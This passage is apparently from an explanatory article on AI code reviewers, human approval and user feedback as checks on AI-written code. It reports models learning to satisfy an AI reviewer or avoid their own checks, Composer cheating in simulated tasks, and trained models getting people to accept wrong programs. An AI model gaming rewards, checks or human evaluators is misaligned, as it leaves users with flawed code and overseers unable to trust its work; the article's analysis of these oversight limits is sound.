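Suppose a correct warning saves 100 units of effort, checking any warning takes 10, and a false alarm adds another 20. The reviewer should then comment only if it is more than 25% sure. For a user who finds warnings harder to check and needs 40 units for each, the threshold rises to 50%. By this rule, the users who know least would see the fewest warnings, although they are also the least likely to find the flaws themselves.

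The AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it may also have the same blind spots. At OpenAI, both are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues argue that checking can still be easier than writing, since one well-chosen test can show that a change is wrong. The reviewer found a large share of known serious problems using a fraction of the computing needed to write the code. But when it had less computing, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The evaluation also included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it can't measure how many both the AI and people missed.

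Using an AI reviewer's verdict as a training reward can recreate the original problem, because the model may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of writing better code. OpenAI uses a more sensitive checker in training than the reviewer it gives to programmers, and watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. By December 2025, OpenAI had seen no sign of this, though it had no direct way to measure it.

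Adding a person to the process does not automatically make it safer. *READY or Not* cites an analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. A person who overrules correct warnings can make a good AI reviewer less useful.

### Will later feedback catch what reviewers miss?

Approval is rarely the last chance to find a problem. One encouraging example is the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI finished releasing on a Friday, recognised as a problem by Sunday and began to withdraw on Monday. Cursor's engineers make a similar argument about Composer, saying that a model that cheats in a simulated task just gets a higher score, but real users trying to get work done will notice and complain.

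Later feedback from users works for faults they can see. For subtle flaws, the feedback has to come from security tests, audits or attacks. Popular software is often tested, audited and attacked, and companies can feed the results back into training. A small application with 50 users may never have an audit, and its owner may not realise that somebody has copied the database.

Cursor can train a new version of Composer on users' reactions within about five hours, but a vulnerability can go unnoticed for months or years. Training may therefore reward the flawed code many times before anyone finds the flaw.

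### Isn't code easier to check than most AI work?

Code has advantages for human review because people can run it, scan it, and keep a test that will catch the same mistake next time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one group judged a model's programs and another judged its answers to questions about long texts. After the model was trained, people accepted 48% of the wrong programs and 65% to 70% of the wrong answers, depending on the type of reward. The comparison is rough, since people had ten minutes for a program and three for an answer, but it supports the idea that code is easier to judge.

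Most of this advantage concerns whether code works, because no number of ordinary tests can rule out every attack.

We can't use detection rates for security flaws to estimate how often people would catch mistakes in other kinds of AI work, such as business advice or research. Approval is likely to be even less reliable where nobody can test the result, and the business users in the study by Virk and Liu did miss serious gaps. But many other mistakes show up without an attacker. A bad sales forecast will eventually differ from the sales figures, whereas insecure password storage can work perfectly for years.
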